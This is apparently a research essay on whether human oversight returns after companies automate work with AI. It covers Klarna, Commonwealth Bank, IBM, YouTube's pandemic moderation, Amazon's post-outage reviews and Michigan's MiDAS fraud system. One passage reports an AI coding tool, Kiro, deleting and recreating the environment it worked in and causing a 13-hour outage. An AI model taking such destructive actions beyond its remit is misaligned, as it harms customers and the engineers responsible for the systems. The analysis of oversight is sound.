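These recruits were probably not the returning customer service agents. Klarna's annual report still describes customer service as outsourced, and it lists no temporary employees and none without guaranteed hours at the end of 2025. If the "Uber type" workers were on the payroll, one would expect them to appear in those categories. They could be among the consultants, but the number of consultants also fell, from 419 to 354. Klarna's workforce statistics therefore show only that the company kept shrinking, and the reversal can't be detected from them.

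Klarna's plans for its own staff didn't change either. Fortune (2024) reported in August 2024, nine months before the admission about quality, that Siemiatkowski was aiming for about 2,000 employees, with no fixed deadline. In February 2026 he expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, through departures and without layoffs. Going from 2,795 employees to 2,000 in four or five years would mean shrinking by less than 10 percent a year, compared with 18 percent in 2025.

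### A correction of quality or a change of message

Klarna may have made a real mistake and corrected it. Siemiatkowski's admission was awkward for a company that promoted itself as an AI pioneer and was about to go public, and people seldom invent awkward admissions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and a bot that couldn't handle complicated questions. She thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to containing costs.

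Klarna's report for the first quarter of 2025 claimed that satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch, but an average can hide the problem that Leggett describes. Suppose that nine in ten customers ask something simple, such as whether a payment went through, and that the bot raises their rating from 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 because it answers at once. The tenth is disputing a debt, and their rating falls from 4.2 to 3.0. The average still rises from 4.38 to 4.44. Both of Klarna's claims could therefore be true if most customers got good service but those who most needed a person got worse service.

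The other reading is that Klarna mainly changed its message. Customers could already reach a human in 2024, so the promise of May 2025 restored nothing that Klarna had formally removed. The company named two new agents, and within about a week its chief executive told a journalist that automation was speeding up. Siemiatkowski has since described the episode partly as an attempt to explain himself better after people reacted angrily to the claim about 700 agents. Leggett wondered how much of the reported cost saving had to do with looking good before the listing.

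The evidence better supports the second reading. If Klarna had reversed its automation, the assistant's share of the chats would have fallen, but it was two thirds both at launch and in May 2025. After that, the amount of work Klarna credits to the assistant kept rising. To the extent that Klarna changed course, the change concerned the people who handle the remaining third. Klarna decided that it had paid too little attention to how good they were and began to look for better ones.

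Klarna brought people back while it was still trying to cut costs and still expected AI to take over more work. Siemiatkowski said he had put too much weight on cost, so the case shows a firm revising its own judgement.

### Scoring the reversal

About fifteen months passed between the launch announcement and the admission. Klarna carried out its decision quickly, with two agents already working when Siemiatkowski announced it, but that speed is weak evidence of how hard it is to rebuild a lost service. Klarna's providers still had a few thousand people answering its customers, while a firm that had closed its last call centre would have had to start from nothing.

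Klarna hasn't published what recruitment and training cost, but the pilot's design suggests they were cheap. Freelancers who work from home need no office, and recruits who already know the app as customers need less training. As in the reviewer example, low one-off costs should let such a firm bring people back after a smaller disappointment with AI, and also let them go again more easily. We don't know how large Klarna's disappointment was, because the company reported only savings.

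By the narrowest count, Klarna restored two agents after an AI assistant had taken over the work of 700, or about 0.3 percent. That figure is too low if the scheme has grown a lot since, which it may have. The share of the assistant's work that went back to people is a better measure, and it is zero on the published figures. Klarna restored, or tried to restore, the quality of the human fallback and left the automation as it was.

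Klarna's promise of access to a human has lasted at least nine months. In the annual report, which the board signed in February 2026, Klarna still tells customers that they can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant can't resolve their problem. Klarna could have quietly dropped the promise when it listed its shares in September 2025 or when it improved the assistant. It is unknown whether the number of people providing this support has grown or shrunk.

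### Who checks the assistant's answers

Klarna has said far less about review than about fallback. Siemiatkowski came closest to describing review in the CBS interview, when he said that the key measure was whether the AI made fewer mistakes than people did on average, and that Klarna monitored this very closely. Someone or something has to check a sample of answers to measure an error rate, so there was probably some review in 2024. He didn't say who did it, how many answers they checked, or whether they could correct an answer after the customer had received it. Without these details, there is no baseline for judging whether Klarna cut review or later restored it.

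The annual report's chapter on consumers describes several ways Klarna might learn of an error. Klarna surveys customers who have used first-line support about whether it solved their problem and how satisfied they were. It records every complaint, classifies it by cause and looks for trends in monthly reports. It encourages all employees to write down problems they see in real interactions, though the outsourced and freelance agents who talk to customers aren't employees. In 2025 it opened an "AI CEO Hotline", where customers give feedback to an AI version of Siemiatkowski and language models pick out the main themes. The chapter doesn't describe anyone reading the assistant's conversations to check whether its answers were correct.

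Klarna documents its supervision of human agents in much more detail than its supervision of the assistant. Its staff hold weekly reviews with the outsourced providers' managers and visit each provider's site at least once a year. It also has a process for finding errors in its anti-money-laundering models before the models go into use. Klarna may well check the assistant in a similar way without describing it in an annual report, but an outsider can't confirm this.

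Surveys and complaints, like fallback, miss errors that customers don't notice, and errors are harder to notice in the assistant's newer tasks. A customer who asks whether a payment arrived can catch a wrong answer by checking her bank account. But if she asks why Klarna refused her credit and the assistant gives a plausible but false reason, she has almost no way to find out.

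## What counts as a reversal

Reported reversals have to be separated by what happened before they can be used as evidence about whether lost human oversight returns. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* lists Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, IBM and Ford as evidence that companies are losing faith in AI's ability to replace people. Klarna looked for better people to handle the chats its bot couldn't, but left the bot's share of the work unchanged. Commonwealth Bank cancelled a round of job cuts, so it didn't have to rebuild anything. And a company that automates its personnel department and then hires salespeople hasn't brought anyone back to that department.

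### Five kinds of case

The phone company's decision to dissolve its refund review team would have been a cancelled cut if the company had announced it but changed its mind before the reviewers left. Commonwealth Bank is the clearest example of a cancelled cut.

In a rehire, the reviewers leave and the company later brings the same people back. It has to find and persuade them, and perhaps pay them more, but they return with most of what they knew. Clear examples are hard to find. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that Ford hired, promoted or rehired 350 "gray beard" engineers over three years, so some of them had never left, although many accounts treat the whole group as rehires.

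In a substitution, people do the work again, but they are different people, such as freelancers or agency staff in a lower-wage country. Klarna's pilot is a partial example, because its freelancers replaced other people, not the chatbot. Here too, a firm can restore its headcount without restoring oversight, for example if the agency workers can flag a refund but not block it.

In a tool swap, a firm withdraws one AI system and later introduces another. For example, a restaurant chain might remove a voice-ordering system that gets orders wrong and have its staff take orders again. This would look like a reversal until the chain installed a better system eighteen months later, showing that the staff were only filling a gap. Commonwealth Bank made a similar swap with its chatbots. Microsoft, which built the new system with the bank, says the bank wound down an older virtual chatbot around early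 2024, moved nearly 700 of its topics to a new platform and launched a generative AI chatbot that November. A report covering only the end of the old chatbot would have missed the bank's move to a new one.

In the last kind, a false reversal, the press reports that a company such as IBM restored jobs it had given to AI, when the company had hired different people for different work.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

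In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a screening system that works out what a caller wants and passes the call to a specialist where necessary, so the people on the phones were the bot's fallback. On 29 July the bank confirmed to Reuters (2025) that it was cutting 45 jobs as it shifted some tasks to AI. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* counted 90 job cuts in total and tied 45 of them to the voice bot. The others seem to have included staff who answered customers in the bank's online chat. The bank was also recruiting for that work in India.

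The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was true, it is hard to see how 2,000 fewer calls could replace the work of 45 people. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply about 1,700 hours, so each avoided call would have had to save about 50 minutes of staff time. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are the work of about nine people. This doesn't prove that the bank miscounted, because the bot may also have saved time by sorting the calls that still reached a person, and some of the 45 may have done other work. The claimed reduction was also small relative to the total number of calls. Microsoft's article mentions a contact centre handling 50,000 phone calls a day, which makes 2,000 a week less than 1 percent, so a slight rise in demand would have cancelled out the reduction.

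The people answering the phones said demand had risen. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members called the bank's claim "an outright lie" and said managers were offering overtime and sending team leaders to take calls. The union asked for the evidence behind the figure of 2,000, but complained in *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank had supplied none and wouldn't explain how it had chosen which jobs to cut. The union then took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission.

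The bank backed down on 21 August, 23 days after confirming the cuts and four days before the next hearing, apparently without a ruling against it. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased and that its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to the staff. A spokesperson told Lee, in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, that the bank's first assessment was an error and the jobs were not redundant.

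It is less clear that the bot failed. Thubron writes that it couldn't do the job as well as a human and that this led to more calls. By the union's account, managers admitted only that they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for some months. That could be true even if the bot worked as intended and customers called more often for some other reason. The bank cancelled the job cuts but doesn't seem to have withdrawn the bot. So the bank may have misjudged how many calls it would get and learned little about the quality of the AI. If so, this case is poor evidence that AI mistakes bring people back.

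The bank also restored less than the headlines suggest. Its reversal covered the 45 jobs tied to the voice bot, half of the 90 that the union had counted. Those workers could keep their current role, take another job at the bank, or leave with a payment. At the bank's annual general meeting that October, one of them, Kathryn Sullivan, told the board that some of the jobs on offer were not the ones people had lost (Rose, *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*). The chairman replied that the bank had made a mistake. The number of the 45 who stayed is apparently not public.

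Sullivan herself didn't go back, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. She had worked at the bank for 25 years and had spent the last few writing scripts for its messaging chatbot, Bumblebee, and testing its responses. Of the people known to have been in this dispute, she came closest to overseeing an AI system, although testing answers during development differs from reviewing what a bot tells customers every day. She had also expected the bank to move her to other work when the project ended. Even so, the bank could offer back all 45 jobs and still lose someone with rare experience in finding the chatbot's mistakes.

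### Why an early discovery is so much cheaper

The bank offered to let people continue in their current roles, which suggests that most of them were still there, although some round-ups say it laid off its staff and then brought them back. It didn't have to recruit or retrain anyone. Changing its mind meant apologizing, facing some embarrassment and paying those who preferred to leave.

This makes a large difference in the example of the phone company's reviewers. They cost $1.0m a year to employ, $0.3m to remove and $0.6m to restore. Suppose that while they are still working out their notice, the company learns that errors would cost $1.1m a year without them. Keeping them for three years costs $3.0m and letting them go costs $3.6m including severance, so the company cancels the cut. If it learns the same thing after they have gone, it does not bring them back, as in the earlier table.

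Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts before carrying them out, so the case is almost worthless as a test of hysteresis, because nothing hard to undo had happened yet. The case does suggest that a delay between announcing a cut and carrying it out can save jobs that would otherwise stay lost, if somebody uses the time to check the firm's figures.

At the bank, the union did this. Its members could see that the phones were busy, and it had a tribunal in which to demand evidence. Many workplaces lack both. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* puts union membership at 13.1 percent of workers in Australia and 9.9 percent in the United States, though a union may sometimes act for colleagues who haven't joined. Even a strong union might have had less evidence if the problem had been wrong answers, because everyone can see a queue of calls growing, but a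 customer who believes a false answer hangs up and shortens the queue.

### What the bank did with its chat workers

Eleven months later the bank was reducing similar work on a larger scale. Brunskill, in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*, summarises a Bloomberg report that hundreds of overseas workers lost their jobs as the bank built AI into the online chat service they supported. Many worked near Johannesburg for Nutun, a South African outsourcing company. Current and former employees said AI took over a growing share of their work while the bank scaled back its contract, and a person familiar with the operation expected it to save tens of millions of dollars a year. These sources were anonymous, and Nutun didn't comment.

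The Nutun workers had much less protection than the 45. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* points out that the duties to consult and pay redundancy under Australia's Fair Work Act generally do not cover contractors. The same bank kept 45 jobs when a union contested its figures and cut several times as many where the workers had no comparable way to contest them. The law may not be the only reason, since the AI had another year to improve and written chat may be easier to automate than phone calls. But the difference is what one would expect if outside pressure was a major reason the bank kept the 45 jobs in 2025.

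The bank's own figures for its Australian call centres are more favourable. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bank had added more than 140 roles there in six months, about three times the number it had tried to cut. People Matters instead reports that the bank had hired more than 140 people since the start of the year. New hires may only fill vacancies, and the bank had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking when it announced the cuts in 2025. If the roles are additional, human fallback on the phones was still in place after the voice bot's first year and had grown. Human fallback in the chat may have shrunk at the same time.

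The share of chats that employees still handle is also uncertain. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without help from an employee. The figure appears to come from Microsoft's article, which says that 84.6 percent of "self-service messaging interactions" were resolved within the messaging channel. The article doesn't say that no employee took part, or explain what counts as resolved. The figure might include customers who gave up or accepted a wrong answer.

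According to Microsoft's article, the bank's system falls back on a person when a customer's language suggests vulnerability. That person receives the conversation with its full context, and an AI assistant supplies a summary and possible replies. The article also mentions safeguards for deploying the system and automated escalation, but it doesn't mention anyone whose job is to check a sample of finished conversations for errors. Because the article is promotional, the bank may have such reviewers even though they aren't mentioned.

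The bank has made other cuts since. The union had counted around 800 job cuts by July 2026, but most of them can't be attributed to AI on the available evidence. The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that in one round of about 120 cuts that April, the union itself described only six jobs as "impacted by automation".

### IBM's missing reversal

IBM often appears on lists of companies that reversed a decision to replace people with AI. Information Age wrote in 2025 that IBM had rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* describes the company as quietly rehiring "to fill the gaps".

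IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave the Wall Street Journal a different account in May 2025. *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) reports him as saying that AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources employees, and that IBM had used the savings to hire programmers and salespeople. PYMNTS's *IBM CEO* quotes him as saying that total employment had risen. In this account, nobody returned to human resources. Even the article with the 8,000 figure in its headline places the new hiring in areas "far removed from traditional HR".

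The error comes from looking at a company's total headcount. If a firm dismisses 300 personnel staff and hires 300 salespeople, it employs as many people as before, but an employee with a question about parental leave still has to ask a chatbot. IBM also may not have laid off everyone whose work it automated. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, notes that IBM didn't specify when the reductions happened. In 2023 Krishna said IBM would slow or pause hiring for jobs that AI could do, so some of the jobs may have disappeared when people left and IBM didn't replace them.

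The story resurfaced in February 2026, when Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, announced a plan to triple entry-level hiring. IBM says the plan covers the United States in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that LaMoreaux told her audience it included software developers and "all these jobs we're being told AI can do", which sounds like a company undoing its automation.

IBM's description of the jobs suggests that this hiring was not a reversal. IBM says it rewrote the jobs because AI could do most of the old entry-level work. A junior developer now spends less time on routine code and more with clients. In human resources, a new recruit no longer answers every employee's question, but steps in when the chatbot falls short, corrects its output and refers problems to managers. AI still does the work it took over, and new employees do the rest. LaMoreaux argued for hiring junior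 staff now because IBM would otherwise have no pipeline of experienced people in three to five years, not because the AI had failed.

IBM's case, then, doesn't count as a return of staff, but it is more useful as an example of how oversight changes. The personnel officer who used to answer questions about leave had no AI system to oversee, whereas her successor is supposed to correct one. This is a small example of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's prediction that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's work. Counting the same jobs before and after would miss this oversight because it is part of jobs that didn't exist before.

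It is hard to say how much oversight these recruits provide. Someone who "steps in when chatbots fall short" is a fallback, and can help only after someone has noticed the problem. IBM's assistant, AskHR, handles 94 percent of routine requests, and IBTimes UK reports that the remaining 6 percent, including cases that need ethical judgment, go to people. If the recruits see only that 6 percent, they will never find wrong answers in the other 94 percent. IBM doesn't seem to have said how many of its new entry-level employees will work in human resources, so tripling the total could add very few people there.

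### How much each kind shows

A rehire would be the best evidence against stickiness, because the firm has lost its people and must bear the cost of getting them back. The evidence would be stronger if those people had been away for a long time and returned with the power to correct or stop the AI. A substitution can show that a firm can find people again, which counts against strict irreversibility. It is weaker evidence that oversight has returned, because the newcomers may lack the knowledge or authority of those who left.

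Cancelled cuts show that firms can correct a decision early, but they don't show whether firms ever reverse cuts they have already made.

Tool swaps are slight evidence of stickiness, because a firm that replaces a disappointing AI system with a better one has passed up a chance to go back to people. Commonwealth Bank's change of chatbots is a weak example. Customers' rising expectations and the old system's age may explain the change, and there is no sign that retiring the old chatbot would have brought staff back. False reversals aren't evidence either way, but counting them makes reversals look more common than they are.

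None of these companies clearly dismissed a team because of AI and then rehired it, so the table has no row for a rehire.

| Case | Kind | What the firm cut | What returned | Time taken | Trigger | Later automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, phone staff | Cancelled cut | 45 jobs, with most staff apparently still in place | An offer to all 45 to stay, move or leave with a payment | 23 days | Rising calls and a union dispute | Hundreds of outsourced chat jobs reportedly gone by July 2026 |
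| Klarna, customer service | Substitution, in part | Outsourced work equal to that of 700 agents | Two freelancers at first, with later numbers unpublished | About 15 months from launch to admission | The chief executive's view that quality had suffered | The assistant's workload kept growing |
| Commonwealth Bank, older chatbot | Tool swap | The chatbot itself | A new chatbot, and no staff as far as is known | Under a year | The old system's closure and demand for instant support | The replacement is itself the automation |
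| IBM, human resources | False reversal | Several hundred people's work | None of the old jobs, but new ones that include correcting a chatbot | Not applicable | Concern about the future supply of experienced staff | AskHR still handles most routine requests |

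## Human review of AI decisions: three cases of removal and return

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank replaced customer service workers, few of whom had ever checked an AI system's work. The cases of YouTube in 2020, Amazon in 2026 and Michigan's unemployment insurance system from 2013 come closer to showing whether lost oversight returns, because the missing or strained check was human review of what software had decided or proposed. But YouTube's return was still partial after a year, Amazon denies part of the story, and the nine years that one study gives for Michigan's reversal probably measure something other than the return of human review.

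### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's machine learning systems flagged videos that might break its rules and sent them to human reviewers. As YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains, the reviewers' decisions also helped train the systems. Each quarter the reviewers cleared millions of the flagged videos.

On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that it was reducing staff at some sites because of COVID-19 and that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. It described the change as temporary. In its log of pandemic updates (YouTube, 2021), it also warned that it might remove some videos that didn't break its rules and take longer to review appeals.

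With few reviewers at work, YouTube let its automated systems remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless. It could instead have limited removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It accepted even lower accuracy for suspected violent extremism and danger to children, where removals more than tripled.

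The table compares the first full quarter under this arrangement with the quarter before. The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication on online video; the appeal figures from the news site MyJoyOnline; and the reinstatement figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. All of these figures originally come from YouTube's own enforcement reports. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

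| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The rise in removals is weak evidence of error, because the total varies a lot. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports almost 9 million removals in the same quarter of 2019, when the reviewers were at work. The success rate of appeals is better evidence. It doubled, even though the earlier quarter already included two weeks of the new arrangement. Some of that increase could come from YouTube narrowing its definition of an appeal in June 2020, but a narrower definition can't explain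 why the number of appeals also doubled.

These figures still give only a wide range for the share of removals that were wrongful. YouTube reinstated 1.4 percent of the videos it removed, so at least about that share were mistakes. If the other removals were wrong as often as those that creators appealed, the share would be around 50 percent, which is surely too high because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Creators appeal fewer than 3 removals in 100, so appeals data can't narrow the range much.

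YouTube had in effect moved human review from before a video's removal to after it. It put extra staff on appeals, so people still corrected errors, but only if the video's creator asked. The company also stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for most videos that no person had reviewed. This made each mistake less harmful, but it also gave creators less reason to appeal.

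About six months after the change, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that more human reviewers were coming back. YouTube sent them first to the areas where it thought they would have the most impact. But the return was slow, and in April 2021 the company said it would "continue to rely more on technology" because infections were rising in some parts of the world.

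It is harder to tell how much review eventually came back. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* gives 4.4 million removals for that quarter, well below the number before the pandemic. Removals would be lower if reviewers were again clearing videos that the systems had wrongly flagged, but changes in what people upload could have the same effect. Automated systems were the first to flag 93 percent of the removed videos, but that figure doesn't show who decided to remove them. YouTube says in its current FAQ that people review flagged content around the clock, but the passage is about videos that users report. YouTube doesn't seem to publish the most useful figure, the share of machine-flagged videos that a person checks before removal.

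Still, YouTube restored some human review without learning anything shocking about its AI, which it knew from the start was less accurate than people. The virus had kept reviewers away, and YouTube put them back to work as they became able to return. This is close to the test described earlier, in which the pressure on oversight eases while the firm's view of the AI stays the same. It counts against the idea that every loss of review persists after the pressure eases.

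YouTube's case was an easy test of whether lost human oversight returns. The company's announcements describe reviewers returning to work rather than a search for new ones, so restoring them probably required little recruitment or training. YouTube had also never decided that it could do without them.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's engineers have always reviewed one another's code, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, and there is no report that the company abolished this check. But AI tools let engineers ship more code, which caused problems in the traditional review process, according to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report on internal documents.

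Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Most of those laid off in October were middle managers, and it is unclear how many people in either group had reviewed code.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed several times. On 2 March it showed customers the wrong delivery times, and the company lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March customers couldn't check out or see prices for nearly six hours, which reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

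Journalists and Amazon disagree about what the company did next. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note it had seen for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In it, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, adds that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

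Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. In a blog post, it said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code.

In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI". This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the incident, although an engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake.

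We can't tell from outside which account of the sign-off rule is right. Both could be right if Treadwell proposed the rule in the note and Amazon never put it into effect.

A second measure is less disputed. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to get a change reviewed by two people, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The restrictions seem to apply to any change to these systems, with or without AI, so Amazon could impose them and still truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI.

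The reset seems to have added to an existing check more than it restored a lost one. Reports describe the second review as an additional approval, and a sign-off rule only for AI-assisted work would also have been new. However, the outage of 5 March, Amazon's most expensive failure that week, reportedly began when someone put a change into production without using the formal documentation and approval process, so the reset also, in part, enforced a rule that Amazon already had.

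Amazon's cloud division had made a similar change a few months earlier. According to the Financial Times, engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Customers lost access to a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool. But it lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards it introduced afterward. This is the firmest evidence that an incident involving AI led Amazon to add human checks, because the company itself reports the new safeguard.

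The 90 days would have ended around June 2026, and neither Amazon nor the press seems to have reported whether the extra approvals ended then. Treadwell's plan suggests the approvals were meant to be temporary. He wrote that Amazon would meanwhile invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning checks by fixed rules and by AI agents. If these safeguards replaced the second reviewer, people did more of the checking for three months before software took over some of it.

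Amazon has since changed what it tells engineers about AI. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports guidance that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean doing better work. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes revised role guidelines that put results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses. This guidance may make engineers more careful about what they accept from an AI tool, but Amazon could have issued it whether or not the second reviewer was still there.

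### When Michigan's automatic findings stopped

Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, went much further in doing without people. According to Dedyaev's *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), it could label someone a fraudster without any human involvement and demand repayment plus a substantial penalty. After its launch in 2013, it falsely accused about 40,000 people. They could appeal in theory, but Dedyaev judges that appeals soon became practically inaccessible. He doesn't describe how staff handled suspected fraud before 2013, so it is unclear what review MiDAS replaced.

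Dedyaev cites the case as proof that such a system is hard to reverse. He writes that a single administrative decision turned MiDAS on, but turning it off took nine years of litigation, a state supreme court ruling and a $20 million settlement.

His own dates don't support this:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Michigan launches MiDAS |
| 2013–2015 | MiDAS makes fraud findings automatically |
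| 2017 | The state settles a lawsuit, *Zynda*, and amends the law |
| 2022 | In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court recognises that victims may recover damages |
| 2024 | A court approves $20 million in compensation |

If the automatic findings ended in 2015, they lasted about two years and stopped before the first intervention that Dedyaev lists. His "nine years" matches the time from the launch to the 2022 ruling, or from the end of the automatic findings to the compensation, but not the interventions, which span seven years, from 2017 to 2024. It seems to measure how long the victims waited for the courts, not how long the machine ran without human review.

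The two delays matter to different people. Ending the automatic findings protects people who claim benefits afterwards, but it doesn't help those whom the system accused in 2014 and who still owe the penalty. They waited until 2024 for a settlement that averages about $500 per false accusation, before any legal fees.

Dedyaev doesn't explain why the automatic findings stopped in 2015. A lawsuit or an outside inquiry may already have been pressuring the state, or its managers may have acted on their own. The reason matters because he states in advance that a reversal through ordinary management, at about the same cost as the original change, would count against his argument.

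It is also unclear whether people took over the decisions. Dedyaev reports that the law now limits how far the system's output can bind a recipient's rights, which suggests that a person helps decide. But he gives no figures on how many of the system's findings staff examine or reject.

### The institutional ratchet

Dedyaev uses Michigan as one of six cases in a wider argument about welfare algorithms. He thinks routine politics pushes these algorithms from supporting recipients towards controlling them, and that only something exceptional, such as a court order, a legislative ban or a scandal, pushes them back. He calls this an "institutional ratchet". It has the same form as the ratchet defined earlier, except that support for recipients is what declines.

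The mechanism is plausible because officials can count the money they save and the fraud they detect, and can present the total at budget time. They find it much harder to count the crises they prevented by helping someone. New York's labour department, for example, publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but couldn't document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked.

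To test the idea, Dedyaev scored each system on six features at two or three points in its life. The features are whether the system does what officials say it does, how well appeals work, how firmly the law entrenches the algorithm, what human oversight exists, which results officials report, and who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone. The 14 snapshots produced 84 scores, based on 52 documents. Systems in Michigan, New York and Illinois moved towards control, while those in Los Angeles County, Washington State and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not.

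The most important result for human oversight, which Dedyaev mentions only briefly, is that oversight stayed largely stable. The changes were mostly in the stated function, the appeals and the legal entrenchment. The study therefore offers evidence of a ratchet in how governments treat benefit recipients, but hardly any of a ratchet in oversight.

A system can easily be supportive without human review, or the reverse. In Los Angeles County, an algorithm helps to select people for homelessness prevention, and a mistake usually means that someone gets help they didn't need. The system would still count as supportive if nobody checked its choices. In Allegheny County, staff use their own judgement when they apply a risk score in child welfare cases, as published override rates confirm. But families there can't appeal, and they are the ones harmed by errors. Allegheny is also slight evidence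 against the idea that human oversight only declines, since staff there have kept using their own judgement for nine years.

"Stable" oversight may also mean that a system had none from the start. Dedyaev's first snapshot of each system dates from its launch. If an agency stops using human decision-makers on the day it switches on the algorithm, the drop comes before the first snapshot, and the score can stay at zero for years. Testing whether oversight falls and does not return would require a snapshot from before the launch.

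The other half of the argument, that going back is far more expensive, rests on Michigan alone, because it is the only case with a forced reversal. Dedyaev counts both the doubtful nine years and the $20 million settlement as costs of reversing course. But the settlement compensates people for harm already done, and the state would have owed it even if restoring human review had been free. The study gives no figure for the cost of restoring review, which is the cost of hiring and training the staff who do it.

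The Washington State case fits the theory awkwardly. The legislature passed two laws in four years to steer a programme for young people leaving foster care towards support, at fairly low cost and through the ordinary process. Dedyaev counts both laws as external interventions and concludes that reinforcing support can be cheap even where undoing control is not. That may be right, but if ordinary laws count as exceptional force, it is hard to imagine a government reversal that would count as routine under the theory.

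The choice of cases also limits the study. Dedyaev picked each one to show a particular part of the ratchet, or its absence, so the proportion that drifted doesn't measure how common drift is. He acknowledges that conflicts leave more documents than quiet changes do. This imbalance probably hides some drift, but it also hides the events that would count most against his argument. For example, an office manager who noticed bad fraud findings and told two caseworkers to start checking them would leave almost no public record.

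Dedyaev did all the coding himself, and some scores required judgement. He gave New York's appeals the same score at both points, for instance, but still counts them as drift because he thinks they got worse within that score. Another coder might disagree, and he publishes his codebook so others can check. He also makes at least one factual error. He describes MiDAS, which began in 2013, as a product of the pandemic, and he relies on this when he argues that crises don't explain the pattern.

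Dedyaev limits the ratchet to systems that punish people, that have no meaningful human oversight or have it only after the algorithm has decided, and that the law increasingly entrenches. Within those limits, the ratchet is a reasonable hypothesis about what happened in Michigan and New York, but it doesn't establish that human review, once removed, needs a court to restore it.

### Review in name only

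Restoring human review adds little oversight if the reviewer approves nearly everything. Dedyaev cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that such oversight often fails to give people meaningful control, and the reviewer may lend legitimacy to the algorithm's decisions.

This problem makes reversals easy to overstate. Suppose a state ends automatic fraud findings and has a caseworker approve each one. If she gets 200 a day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, barely enough to open the file and too little to call the employer. The state can still truthfully say that a human makes every decision. The accused may even be worse off, because a judge may be less suspicious of a finding with a caseworker's name on it.

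Dedyaev scores nominal review by how often reviewers reject what the system proposes, but the rejection rate means little without the error rate. If one finding in ten is wrong and the caseworker rejects one in a hundred, she misses at least nine tenths of the errors. If only one finding in a hundred is wrong, the same rejection rate might mean she catches them all. To tell the difference, the agency could have someone thoroughly examine a random sample of findings, or slip known errors into her queue and see whether she notices.

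By this standard, YouTube had real review before the pandemic. Its reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter, at a time when the company was removing about 6 to 9 million, so they were rejecting a substantial share of the systems' flags. This doesn't show that they caught every error.

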